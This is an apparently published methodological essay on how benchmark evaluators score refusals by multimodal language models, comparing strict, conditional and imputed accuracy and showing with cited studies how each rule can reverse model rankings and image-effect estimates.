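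People should label a sample of outputs without seeing the model's name or the judge's decision. The sample should cover every model and prompt, because a judge that works well on one model's refusals may miss another's. Along with overall agreement, the report should give separate counts of answers mislabelled as refusals and refusals the judge missed, because both errors reduce agreement equally but shift the refusal rate in opposite directions.

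Finally, the evaluator should repeat the analysis without the mixed responses. Suresh and colleagues dropped every pair of replies that included a mixed one, and their main conclusions about instructions and training held. Dropping replies also changes the set of questions, so it helps to count the mixed responses as refusals and then as answers too. If a model gives 60 clear refusals, 25 clear answers and 15 mixed responses, its refusal rate is 75% if the mixed responses count as refusals, 60% if they count as answers, and 71% if the evaluator drops them.

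## Scoring refusals: as errors, left out, filled in or replaced by another model's answer

After labelling every reply, an evaluator still has to decide how to score refusals. The evaluator can count them as errors, leave them out of the calculation, give them partial credit or replace them with another model's answers. This choice can change which of two models ranks higher, even though their replies stay the same.

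### Three accuracies and two bounds

As before, a test has N questions, of which the model answers C correctly and refuses R. Strict accuracy divides the correct answers by all the questions, so a refusal counts as an error:

strict accuracy = C / N

Conditional accuracy divides them by the answered questions only:

conditional accuracy = C / (N − R)

Imputed accuracy credits each refusal with g, an estimate of the chance that the model would have been right if it had answered:

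imputed accuracy = (C + gR) / N

Setting g to zero turns imputed accuracy into strict accuracy. Setting g to C / (N − R), the model's accuracy on the questions it did answer, turns it into conditional accuracy:

(C + R × C / (N − R)) / N = C / (N − R)

Leaving refusals out gives the same score as assuming the model would have been right as often on the questions it refused as on those it answered.

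Nobody knows g without asking the questions again, but it must lie between 0 and 1. If the model had answered everything, its accuracy would have been somewhere between

C / N and (C + R) / N.

The distance between these bounds is R / N, the refusal rate. If a model refuses 2% of the questions, the scoring rule can shift its accuracy by at most two points. If it refuses 30%, the rule can easily shift its accuracy by more than a real difference between two models.

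Strict accuracy measures how often a user who asks the model every question gets a correct answer. That suits a licensing exam, or a product whose users have no other source of answers. But strict accuracy favours guessing unless the test penalises wrong answers. With five options, a blind guess scores 0.2 of a mark on average, while a refusal scores zero. Strict accuracy also counts justified refusals as errors if some questions are unanswerable.

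Conditional accuracy shows how far to trust the model once it has answered, which matters if a person handles the questions it refuses. As a ranking it can be absurd. A model that answers one question out of 1,000, gets it right and refuses the rest scores 100%. The figure needs coverage beside it, and the product of the two is strict accuracy:

C / (N − R) × (N − R) / N = C / N

Imputed accuracy estimates how the model would score if it had to answer every question. It suits tests meant to measure what a model knows or can see, rather than its willingness to answer. It can mislead because g is usually an assumption, and a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell how much of it the evaluator observed.

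### The mathematics study under each rule

Croteau and Heffernan treated refusals as errors, but they also published the counts behind their scores, so anyone can apply the other rules. The table applies them to the 1,128 runs per model that included the figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Strict | Conditional | If every refusal were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 650 | 357 | 121 | 57.6% | 64.5% | 68.4% |
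| o3 | 604 | 309 | 215 | 53.5% | 66.2% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 482 | 470 | 176 | 42.7% | 50.6% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4 | 458 | 313 | 357 | 40.6% | 59.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 425 | 553 | 150 | 37.7% | 43.5% | 51.0% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 389 | 664 | 75 | 34.5% | 36.9% | 41.1% |

On strict accuracy, which counts refusals as errors, o4-mini scores four points higher than o3. On conditional accuracy, which leaves refusals out, o3 scores higher because it gave 48 fewer wrong answers, though it also gave 46 fewer correct ones. The order of GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 also reverses, with Grok 4 two points behind on strict accuracy and nearly nine ahead on conditional accuracy. Grok 4 refused about twice as often as GPT-4.1 and gave 157 fewer wrong answers.

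Imputed accuracy shows how much an evaluator has to assume to get each reversal. If the same g applies to two models, with counts C1 and R1 for the first and C2 and R2 for the second, they tie when

g = (C1 − C2) / (R2 − R1).

For o3 to overtake o4-mini, both models would have had to get more than 49% (46/94) of their refused questions right, which is a lot to expect on questions they declined. For Grok 4 to overtake GPT-4.1, the rate is only 13% (24/181). Blind guessing would rarely reach 13% here, because the questions ask for a number or an expression, but the models had the figures and might have worked out some of the answers.

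Using the same g for both models is also an assumption. Grok 4 refuses nearly a third of the time, so it probably declines more questions that it could have solved. If so, its g is higher than GPT-4.1's and the reversal comes sooner.

The bounds don't depend on either assumption. The lower bound for o4-mini is 57.6% and the upper bound for GPT-4o is 51.0%, so o4-mini ranks higher for any values of g. But only five of the 15 pairs of models have bounds that don't overlap, and the ranking within the other ten pairs depends on the values of g.

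The bounds also do not account for chance variation between questions. Croteau and Heffernan count a question as solved if at least two of three runs were right. By that measure, GPT-4.1 solved 45 questions that Grok 4 did not, and Grok 4 solved 36 that GPT-4.1 did not. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time, so GPT-4.1's lead is weak evidence even under strict scoring. The split between o4-mini and o3 was 44 to 24, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

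Strict accuracy may be preferable for these runs, since the figures were present and most of the questions were answerable. Croteau and Heffernan examined 15 questions that at least one of the three non-reasoning models solved and none of the three reasoning models did. They checked one reasoning model's reply to each question, and eight of the 15 replies were refusals. These refusals look like failures because another model had answered the same questions correctly. But in eight of the 15 correct replies from non-reasoning models, the model had misread the figure and still reached the right answer, which makes the comparison less clear.

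*SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a second published case in which leaving out unattempted questions reverses the order of two models. It tested 18 multimodal models on 2,025 short factual questions about images and reported correct, incorrect and unattempted answers separately. ByteDance's Doubao-vision-pro-128k answered 39.7% correctly and did not attempt 20.8%. InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, an open model, answered 45.4% correctly and did not attempt 5.9%. On attempted questions alone, Doubao led by 50.1% to 48.3%. Among the 18 models, Doubao ranked 12th by accuracy on all questions and sixth by accuracy on attempted questions.

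Cheng and colleagues also report an F-score, whose values match the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. Written in counts, that is

2 / (N/C + (N − R)/C) = C / (N − R/2).

The F-score in effect counts half of the refusals as errors and leaves out the other half. On this measure, InternVL again leads Doubao, 46.8% to 44.3%. A single number is convenient for a leaderboard, but the F-score is harder to interpret than either accuracy because it measures neither the share of questions the model got right nor how reliable its answers are.

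### Which questions drop out

Refusals tend to cluster by subject, image type or difficulty rather than occur at random, and the pattern differs from model to model. The answered questions are therefore often not a fair sample of the test, and conditional accuracy can be a poor estimate of how a model would have done on all of it.

*OneScene-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine several views of a scene, reports an extreme case of uneven refusals. In a run without images, Google's Gemma 4 31B refused all 300 questions about consistency and 293 of 300 about spatial reasoning, but only 21 of 700 about counting. Of the 686 questions it answered, 679 were about counting, so its conditional accuracy, which leaves out refusals, would almost entirely measure counting. Three other models refused nothing, so their conditional accuracy would cover all 1,300 questions and would not be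 comparable with Gemma's.

Averages can hide this, because the refusal rate for the whole test is an unremarkable 47%. Reporting accuracy and refusals separately for each type of question would reveal it.

Leaving out refusals can also remove whole groups of related questions from a score. In *HourVideo*, a benchmark of questions about long videos from November 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to answer 2,134 of 12,976 questions, or 16.45%. GPT-4 failed to answer fewer than 0.4%, whether it worked from the text alone or from written captions of the video. *HourVideo* lists content filters and privacy among the possible reasons for such refusals. Gemini answered questions about only 445 of the 500 videos, so a score that left out its refusals would not cover the other 55. If those 55 had an average number of questions, they account for about two thirds of the questions Gemini failed to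 answer.

Refused questions may also be harder. *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics* (Kaczmarczyk, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2024) used 945 cases from a weekly picture quiz run by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with image input, answered 718 of them. It often declined the others, saying it could not provide diagnoses or interpret medical images. The journal's readers had averaged 50.0% correct on the cases GPT-4V answered and 47.6% on the rest.

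That gap is small and would barely distort a conditional score on its own. But the answered cases also had smaller images and longer text, which might have made them easier for a model that handles text better than images. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues used strict scoring, which counted the 227 unanswered cases as not correct. Anthropic's three Claude 3 models answered every case and ranked above GPT-4V, which lost 24% of the available marks on cases it didn't answer.

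Radiologists tested GPT-4V at about the same time for *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis* (2024), asking it to name the scan type, body part and disease in 230 images. They instead left out the images for which the model replied "unknown" or declined. For scan type, this removed nine images and gave an accuracy of 100% (221 out of 221). Counting the nine as errors would give 96.1%.

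When the model was asked to identify the part of the body, 13 images were excluded and it scored 189 out of 217, or 87.1%, compared with 82.2% under strict scoring. Ultrasound was by far the hardest image type for this task, with 60.9% correct compared with 97% for CT and 100% for X-rays. It was also the only type with fewer scored images than in the first task, down from 68 to 64. Those four images are too few to change the overall result much, but they all came from the type on which the model was least accurate.

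Changing the prompt can also change which cases are scored. *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology* (2024) describes sending GPT-4V multiple-choice questions about 52 pathology cases and resubmitting each refused question up to twice. The model answered 28 of the 52 without any details about the patient and 47 with them. Conditional accuracy would therefore be calculated on different sets of cases, so a difference between the two scores could come from the 19 or more additional cases instead of the added information.

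Cut-off and unreadable outputs can also be left out of the denominator. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) separates abstentions from outputs that reached the length limit and outputs that its program couldn't read, and it calculates some accuracies on answered questions only. A model may reach the length limit more often on hard questions, so dropping cut-off outputs could inflate its accuracy, just as dropping refusals could. Separate counts for each group show readers which outputs a score excludes.

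Conditional accuracy is only slightly misleading when there are few refusals. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports accuracy on accepted questions alongside the rate of false abstentions. In one comparison, a looser threshold lowered false abstentions from 6.0% to 2.2%, while accuracy on accepted questions fell only from 37.1% to 36.8%.

### Scoring the questions that every model answered

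Evaluators can make conditional scores comparable by keeping only the questions that all the models answered. Each model is then scored on the same questions, so evaluators can compare two models with a paired test, which looks at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

*GPT-4 Turbo with Vision fails to outperform text-only GPT-4 Turbo*, an early study from 2024 of Japan's specialist examination in radiology, did something close to this. It removed every question with an image that OpenAI's interface rejected, even for the text-only model, which never received the images. Both models were therefore scored on the same 139 questions. The model with images got 62 right and the text-only model got 57, a difference that was not statistically significant.

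Without such a step, two models can be scored on different questions even when neither refuses any. In *Performance Evaluation of GPT-4o and o1-Preview*, from November 2024, GPT-4o answered 160 questions from a Japanese certificate examination for X-ray work and got 99 right. OpenAI's o1-preview couldn't take images, so it took only the 150 questions without graphics. A fair comparison would require rescoring GPT-4o on the same 150.

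The cost of a common set is that it shrinks with every model added. In the mathematics study, the refusal counts alone show how small it could get. If o3 and o4-mini never refused the same run, they would have 792 of the 1,128 runs in common. If all of o4-mini's refusals coincided with o3's, they would have 913. With all six models, the common set could be anywhere from 34 to 771 runs. (Runs of different models have no natural partners, so the evaluator would also have to decide whether to match first runs with first runs or to require an answer in all three.)

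A smaller set of questions makes it harder to detect a difference between models. *Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models*, from April 2026, tested five multimodal models on the same 106 questions from an examination for American trainee radiologists. Their accuracies ranged from 65.1% to 76.4%, a spread of 11 points that was not statistically significant (p = 0.281). Losing another 30 or 40 questions to refusals would have made a difference even harder to detect.

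The common set also tends to contain the easier questions, and the model that refuses most often largely determines which ones. Consider an invented test of 60 easy and 40 hard questions. Model A gets 54 easy and 10 hard questions right, or 64% overall. Model B gets 48 and 24 right, or 72%. If the evaluator adds a third model that refuses every hard question, the common set shrinks to the 60 easy ones. A then scores 90% and B scores 80%, so their ranking reverses even though neither model's answers have changed.

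For that reason, a common-set score works best as a check on a ranking from the full test. If two models keep the same order on both, differences in what they refused are unlikely to explain the gap between them. If the order changes, the evaluator should look at the excluded questions, and perhaps compare the models two at a time so that a third model's refusals don't remove questions from the comparison.

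The scoring rule for refusals doesn't affect accuracy when every model answers every question, but readers need to know that this happened. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models on 298 radiology questions. They state that all the responses were valid, with none missing, refused, excluded or imputed. Strict and conditional accuracy are therefore the same, and neither Gemini 3 Pro's 89.9% nor the next model's 78.9% depends on how refusals are scored.

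### Filling in the missing answers

Some evaluators use the prompt to prevent refusals. Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, returned to the Japanese radiology examination with eight newer models and 233 questions. They told the models to choose an answer even if they weren't confident, and scored each model out of all 233 questions. The best model, o3, got 168 right, or 72%.

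Requiring models to answer every question replaces refusals with each model's own guesses. This gives a clear ranking of how well the models do when they have to answer. But the evaluator can't tell which questions a model would have declined, so Hirano and colleagues' results can't show whether o3 would have admitted uncertainty about some of the 65 questions it got wrong.

A forced-guess probe keeps that record by first letting the model refuse, then asking the refused questions again with explicit permission to guess. The evaluator uses the accuracy of the guesses as g. Xun and colleagues did this for the Japanese licensing questions that GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had refused when the images were missing. The second prompt told the models to give their best guess even if they couldn't see the figure. GPT-5 gave usable answers to 250 of the 260 questions it had refused, and GPT-5 mini to 475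 of 486. Xun and colleagues report accuracies of 25.0% and 24.5%, respectively, compared with about 20% for random choice.

Xun and colleagues describe these figures as accuracies on the questions that received an answer, but the remaining non-answers seem to have counted as errors. No whole number out of the 250 answered questions rounds to 25.0%, whereas 65 out of 260 is exactly 25.0%. Similarly, 119 out of 486 gives 24.5%, and no whole number out of the 475 answered questions does. Leaving out the non-answers would raise g only slightly, to 26.0% and 25.1%, but the discrepancy shows how easily the choice of scoring rule can go unnoticed in a calculation.

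The probe gives direct evidence that refused questions can be much harder than answered ones. After the parser update, GPT-5 mini had 524 refusals among 2,579 questions, and its accuracy without images was about 49.2% under strict scoring and 61.7% under conditional scoring. Conditional scoring implies that it would also have got 61.7% of the refused questions right. The probe found 24.5%. Using that value for g adds

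0.245 × 524 / 2,579 = 5.0 points

to strict accuracy, for an imputed accuracy of about 54%. Leaving the refusals out adds 12.5 points, or two and a half times as much.

With 475 answers, random variation alone gives the estimate of g a margin of about four points either way. Telling the model to guess may also change how it approaches a question, since Asadi and colleagues found that models without images scored lower when they knew they were guessing. The estimate also applies only to the model, questions and condition that produced it, so a g of 25% from five-option questions without images cannot be assumed to hold for Grok 4's refusals on open mathematics questions with figures. If an evaluator used it there, o4-mini would stay ahead of o3 (60.3% to 58.3%), but Grok 4 would pass GPT-4.1 (48.5% to 46.6%).

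Evaluators who don't run a probe sometimes set g to chance. A parser that replaces each refusal with a random option in effect does the same. Chance is reasonable when the model has no useful information, which the probe's near-random results suggest was true for those questions. It is probably too low when the model can rule out some options.

In content labelling, an evaluator may give every refused item the same fixed label, because a refusal can look like a sign of the item's category. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, asked GPT-4o mini whether memes were hateful. It refused 144 of the 487 memes it processed, giving a generic safety message. These were safety refusals, unlike the evidence-based refusals in the licensing exams, but both kinds leave items without an answer.

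Selvanayagam and Kurti state that their main scores cover the 343 memes with a prediction. Their table of correct and incorrect labels also has a title that says it excludes refusals. Yet its four cells add up to 487:

| | Predicted not hateful | Predicted hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | 258 | 104 |
| Hateful | 12 | 113 |

The table makes sense only if the refusals received labels, so a reader can't tell from it how accurate the model's own predictions were. If every refusal was labelled "hateful", overall accuracy is 371/487, or 76.2%, but accuracy on the 343 real predictions could be anything from 75.2% to 96.5%, depending on how many of the refused memes were in fact hateful (between 40 and 113).

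The choice of label also affects the score, because filling in "hateful" turns every refusal of a harmless meme into a false alarm. The refused memes included one with harmless text about India and another that used a familiar picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing. A platform that automatically hides whatever the model declines to process would want those false alarms in the score, but a researcher testing whether the model understands memes would not, because the model never classified those memes.

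### Using another model's answer

An evaluator can also fill the gaps with a second model. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right. For the 20 it refuses, the evaluator substitutes the answers of model B, which gets 5 right. The reported accuracy is

(60 + 5) / 100 = 65%.

This 65% combines the results of two models and is not the accuracy of either. A's strict accuracy is 60% and its conditional accuracy is 75%. B's accuracy on the whole test could be anywhere from 5% to 85%, since nobody has scored its answers to the other 80 questions. If a table lists the 65% under A's name, A's reported score depends on which substitute the evaluator chose. A substitute that got 15 of the 20 right would raise that score to 75% without any change in A.

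This also makes A and B harder to compare. The same 20 answers appear in both models' results, so any difference between their scores comes entirely from the other 80 questions, even though each score is calculated over all 100.

The 65% is a legitimate result for a system that actually passes A's refusals to B. The evaluator should then say that the score combines both models and report their separate results, 60 out of 80 for A and 5 out of 20 for B, which are more informative than the total. B was right on only a quarter of the questions it took over, so either those questions were hard or B is weak. B's accuracy on the 80 questions A answered would help to show which.

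Clear published examples of replacing one model's refusal with another model's answer are scarce in multimodal evaluation. The nearest is in the 2024 study of medical picture quizzes, where Kaczmarczyk and colleagues combined the answers of the three Claude 3 models and GPT-4V by majority vote. Only the Claude models could contribute an answer on the 227 cases that GPT-4V didn't answer, so the set of models in the vote changed from case to case. However, the study openly reported the result as the group's, and the group did no better than Claude 3 Haiku alone. Examples may be scarce partly because of poor reporting, since a finished table of labels doesn't show which model produced each one.

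Replacing one model's refusals with another's answers especially distorts measures of agreement. Researchers who label images with two models often report how much the models agree, as evidence that the labels are reliable. Suppose models A and B are asked whether each of 100 photographs shows a protest. B labels all of them, A refuses 20, and the two agree on 60 of the remaining 80. Each model answers "yes" to half of those 80, and B also answers "yes" to half of the full 100. Cohen's kappa, which Croteau and Heffernan used to measure their raters' agreement beyond chance, then depends on how researchers score the 20 refusals.

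| Treatment of A's refusals | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third label, "refused" | 60% | 40% | 0.33 |
| Left out | 75% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Replaced with B's labels | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |

In the last row, 20 of the 80 agreements come from comparing B's label with itself. The labels therefore look more reliable the more often A refuses, and agreement would be perfect if A refused every photograph. Leaving the refusals out avoids this, but the kappa of 0.50 then covers only the photographs that A labeled, which may be the clearest ones.

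Scoring refusals as errors also affects measured agreement between models. Croteau and Heffernan calculated kappa between pairs of models to see whether they solved the same mathematics questions. They classed each question as solved or not solved, and counted refusals as not solved. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 had a kappa of 0.56, and 180 of the 376 questions were solved by neither model. If Grok 4 refused one of these questions and GPT-4.1 answered it wrongly, the calculation counts this as agreement, although a student would have had quite different experiences with the two systems. Croteau and Heffernan acknowledge that kappa could instead cover only the attempted questions, or use separate categories for correct, wrong and refused.

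## Measuring how much the image helps when models refuse without it

The image effect is the accuracy with the image minus the accuracy on the same questions without it. Models usually refuse far more often without the image, so the scoring rule for refusals mainly changes the accuracy without the image. On the Japanese licensing questions, GPT-5 mini's image effect is 23.1 points if refusals count as errors and 12.2 points if the evaluator leaves them out.

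### Asking each question twice

GPT-5 averaged 95.1% on the text-only questions in these exams and 78.8% on the questions with images. The two groups contain different questions, so the lower score doesn't mean the images made it worse. Xun and colleagues therefore ran the 2,579 image questions twice on each of 20 models, once with the images and once without. Each question has one of four outcomes. The examples are Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to questions from the 2021 physicians' exam.

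| Share | With images | Without images | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p11 | Right | Right | Which measure defines categories A1 to A3 in a chart of kidney disease |
| p10 | Right | Wrong | Which hormone a line on a chart represents |
| p01 | Wrong | Right | How to treat a vomiting newborn, with an X-ray study of her gut |
| p00 | Wrong | Wrong | Which part of the heart looks abnormal on a CT scan |

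The two accuracies and the image effect follow from these shares:

accuracy with images = p11 + p10

accuracy without images = p11 + p01

image effect = p10 − p01.

In the newborn's case, the text mentions steady weight gain and daily stools. Without the X-rays, Gemini interpreted these as signs of harmless reflux and correctly chose laying her on her right side. When given the X-rays, it misread them as showing a twisted bowel and chose emergency surgery.

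The image effect can be small even when removing the images changes whether many answers are right. Hulu-Med 4B, a small medical model, has an image effect of only 0.3 points, but removing the images changed whether it was right on 16.3% of the questions. It got 8.3% of the questions right only with the images and 8.0% right only without them. Xun and colleagues attribute changes like these in the medical models to random drift, because the same models score no better than chance with images when the answer options are pictures.

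The number of changed questions also determines how precise the image effect is. For N questions, its standard error is

√[(p10 + p01 − (p10 − p01)²) / N].

GPT-5 mini's image effect has a margin of error of about two points either way. Xun and colleagues identify Hulu-Med 14B as the only model that images harmed, but its effect of −1.0 points is small enough to be due to chance.

The average gain also depends on the kind of image. The six proprietary models gained, on average, 38.1 points from drawings of molecules, 24.4 from charts and tables, 9.2 from radiology scans and 0.8 from endoscopy pictures.

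### Three image effects from the same replies

The four outcomes don't include refusals. Xun and colleagues count a refusal as wrong, so a question that a model refuses without the image falls under p10 if the model gets it right with the image, and under p00 otherwise. In the main text they describe the GPT-5 models' refusals as "a small fraction" of responses. In an appendix they report rates of 11.2% for GPT-5 and 20.3% for GPT-5 mini, and recalculate the image effect under two other rules for scoring refusals.

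| Model | Refused without images | Refusals as errors | Refusals left out | Refusals imputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 22.9 | 17.0 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20.3% | 23.1 | 12.2 | 18.1 |

GPT-5 mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5 when refusals count as errors, but GPT-5 scores higher under the other two rules. GPT-5 mini's 0.2-point lead is only about five questions and could easily be chance. GPT-5's 2.0-point lead under imputation isn't conclusive either, but its 4.8-point lead when refusals are left out is too large to be due to chance. However, that last comparison uses different questions for each model, because the models refused different numbers of them.

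The imputed figures are easy to reproduce. They credit each refusal with the model's accuracy in the forced-guess probe, which was 25.0% for GPT-5 and 24.5% for GPT-5 mini. This raises the accuracy without images and lowers the image effect by the same amount:

GPT-5: 22.9 − 0.250 × 11.2 = 20.1

GPT-5 mini: 23.1 − 0.245 × 20.3 = 18.1.

If both models guess equally well, the order reverses once they get about 2% of the refused questions right (0.2 / 9.1), and even blind guessing should do much better than that.

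Figures that exclude refusals depend on which runs the evaluator drops those questions from. If Xun and colleagues had dropped them only from the run without images, GPT-5 mini's accuracy there would be 61.7%, and its image effect would be 72.3 − 61.7 = 10.6 points. The published 12.2 points fits only if they also dropped the same questions from the run with images. Dropping them from both runs is better, since otherwise the two accuracies would cover different questions.

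The published figures also reveal how the models did on the refused questions once they had the images. Let E be the image effect with refusals as errors, r the refusal rate and E_c the image effect with refusals left out. The share of all questions that the model refused without the image but got right with it is then

q = E − (1 − r) × E_c.

This gives 7.8% for GPT-5 and 13.4% for GPT-5 mini. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers gives six outcomes instead of four, shown here as percentages of all questions.

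| Without images | GPT-5, right with images | GPT-5, wrong with images | GPT-5 mini, right with images | GPT-5 mini, wrong with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 53.2 | 3.7 | 44.6 | 4.6 |
| Wrong | 18.8 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 16.2 |
| Refused | 7.8 | 3.4 | 13.4 | 6.9 |

Xun and colleagues call p10 "image-enabled correction". But for GPT-5 mini, nearly half of p10 (13.4 of 27.7 points) comes from questions the model had refused to answer without the image, so there was no wrong answer to correct. The image did help with these questions, but by replacing a refusal with a right answer rather than by fixing a mistake.

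### Why the conservative rule gives the largest effect

Xun and colleagues call counting refusals as errors "the most conservative" rule. It is conservative for accuracy, because the model gets no credit for an answer it didn't give. But the image effect is the accuracy with images minus the accuracy without them, so counting refusals without images as errors makes the effect as large as possible.

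If the models had answered every refused question, their image effects could have been anywhere from E − r to E, which is 11.7 to 22.9 points for GPT-5 and 2.8 to 23.1 points for GPT-5 mini. The published main results are the upper ends of these ranges.

This affects comparisons with models that rarely refuse. When refusals count as errors, GPT-5 mini has the largest image effect of the 20 models, followed by GPT-5 and then Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 20.4 points. With imputation, Gemini comes first, though its lead of 0.3 points is too small to be meaningful, and GPT-5 mini falls to third. When refusals are left out, GPT-5 mini drops to sixth, behind the open models Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.6V. Gemma's figure of 14.7 points may be too high, because Xun and colleagues did not correct it for the model's many non-answers.

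Leaving refusals out has the opposite fault, because it in effect assumes that the image would help as much on the refused questions as on the answered ones. With the images, GPT-5 mini correctly answered about 66% (13.4 / 20.3) of the questions it refused without them. If the images added 12.2 points on those questions, as on the answered ones, it would have gotten about 54% right without them, but it got 24.5% right in the forced-guess probe. For GPT-5, the corresponding figures are about 53% and 25.0%.

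This is because both models refused mostly where they needed the image. Leaving out those questions removes many of the cases where the image helps most, so the better a model recognises these cases, the smaller its measured image effect. Xun and colleagues argue that both alternatives represent the use of visual evidence better than the main rule does. The probe supports imputation much more strongly than leaving refusals out.

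Counting refusals as errors still shows how many more correct answers a user gets by attaching the image. It is less suitable for comparing how well two models use images, because a model can increase its image effect by refusing more often without them. For example, on questions whose options are pictures, GPT-5 mini scored 8.1% without the images, when guessing would have given about 20%, so its refusals alone add about 12 points to its image effect.

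### Were the refused questions really beyond the models?

Xun and colleagues conclude from the forced-guess probe that the models guessed correctly at close to the chance rate of about 20%, and therefore refused because they were uncertain. GPT-5 gave 65 correct answers, compared with about 52 expected from blind guessing, and GPT-5 mini gave 119, compared with about 97. If the models were guessing blindly, results at least this far from 20% would occur about 5% of the time for GPT-5 and less than 2% of the time for GPT-5 mini.

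The true chance rate is also probably a little lower than 20%. About 22% of all scored questions, including text-only ones, require more than one option, and the scorer gives no partial credit. A random choice of two options out of five is right one time in ten. If the refused questions include the same share of multiple-answer questions, and all of those require two options out of five, the chance rate is about 18%. Some questions have only four options, which raises the rate.

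The models' accuracy on the questions they refused was near chance but slightly above it, so they had a little information about those questions. They may have been able to rule out an option or two, or to answer a few of the questions outright.

This hardly changes the image effect. If we use 20% instead of the measured accuracies, the effect changes by less than one point for each model, to 20.7 points for GPT-5 and 19.0 for GPT-5 mini. The prompt could cause a larger error, since telling a model to guess may lower its accuracy. But even if both models could have got 35% of the refused questions right, the effect would still be 19.0 points for GPT-5 and 16.0 for GPT-5 mini.

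### An image effect that changes sign

Leaving out refusals separately in each condition can produce absurd results when a model refuses almost everything without the image. In Croteau and Heffernan's mathematics study, Grok 4 answered only 13 of 1,128 runs without the figures, and got ten of them right. With the figures it answered 771 runs and got 458 right. If refusals count as errors, its image effect is

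458/1,128 − 10/1,128 = 40.6% − 0.9% = +39.7 points.

If each accuracy covers only the answered runs, it is

458/771 − 10/13 = 59.4% − 76.9% = −17.5 points.

The second result suggests that the figures made Grok 4 worse at questions designed to be unsolvable without them. The same thing happens with two of the other five models.

| Model | Runs answered without figures | Image effect, refusals as errors | Image effect, refusals left out separately |
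|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | +36.8 | +15.7 |
| Grok 2 Vision | 52 | +32.9 | +2.3 |
| o3 | 27 | +52.0 | +3.2 |
| o4-mini | 44 | +55.0 | −3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26 | +41.3 | −10.9 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | +39.7 | −17.5 |

The last column compares two very different sets of runs. The models tried most of the questions, including hard ones, when they had the figures, but only a few when they didn't. A natural assumption about the missing figure often gave the right answer to those few. The better a model was at picking them out, the more the figures appear to lower its accuracy.

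Using the same questions in both conditions, as Xun and colleagues did, would remove this bias, but it would leave at most 13 runs for Grok 4, too few to measure the effect. Imputing results for the refused runs is more useful here. Even if all of Grok 4's refusals with the figures are counted as wrong, the image effect would fall to zero only if Grok 4 would have been right in 40% of the runs it refused without the figures (448 of 1,115). It is very unlikely to guess a number or an expression correctly that often, so the effect is clearly positive.

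Labels that compare replies instead of scores have a similar weakness. Ben-Levi and colleagues treat a reply with the image as grounded in it if the model said it couldn't tell when asked without the image. A prompt that encourages refusals in the run without images would therefore increase the number of replies counted as grounded, even if the replies with images stayed the same.

### Low accuracy without images

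Evaluators often take near-zero accuracy without images as proof that a benchmark tests vision. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about open-ended questions on 540 images. Each image comes with a question from an existing benchmark and four harder ones written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six open models scored 1% to 9% on every set of questions without the images, and 40% to 69% on the original questions with them. Singla and colleagues conclude that the questions cannot be answered from the text alone.

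That conclusion may be right, but the scores don't establish it. A judge model checked only whether each reply matched the correct answer, so a refusal would score the same as a wrong answer, and the paper reports no refusal counts. If the models mostly guessed wrong, the text gave them little useful information, but if they mostly refused, some of the questions could still be answerable from the text. The models in the mathematics study also scored below 3% without figures, almost entirely because they refused, but in that study people had checked that the text was insufficient.

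Singla and colleagues didn't run the proprietary models without images, partly because of the cost. One of those models, GPT-5 mini, refused a fifth of Xun and colleagues' questions when it had no image. Including it in the no-image test would make refusal counts more important, and asking the refused questions again with permission to guess would be a cheap check.

Some models hardly ever refuse, which makes the image's effect on their accuracy easier to interpret. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 96% with the pictures and 50% without them, the score expected from random guessing. When the researchers added an "unknown" option, six of the seven models never chose it without a picture, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. The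 scoring rule for refusals would barely change image effects like these.

When Lan and colleagues mixed heavy random noise into the pictures, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 78% of the time. An evaluator who used noisy pictures as the comparison would therefore again have to decide how to score "unknown" answers. Without the "unknown" option, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 60% on the noisy POPE pictures, 36 points below its normal score. If it chose "unknown" for 81% of them and the evaluator counted those answers as errors, it could score at most 19%, and the gap would grow to at least 77 points. Oddly, the same model never responded that it didn't know when it had no picture at all.

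### How much accuracy survives without images

Asadi and colleagues measure how much images help with a ratio instead of a difference. Their "mirage score" is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) on six benchmarks, and report that the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

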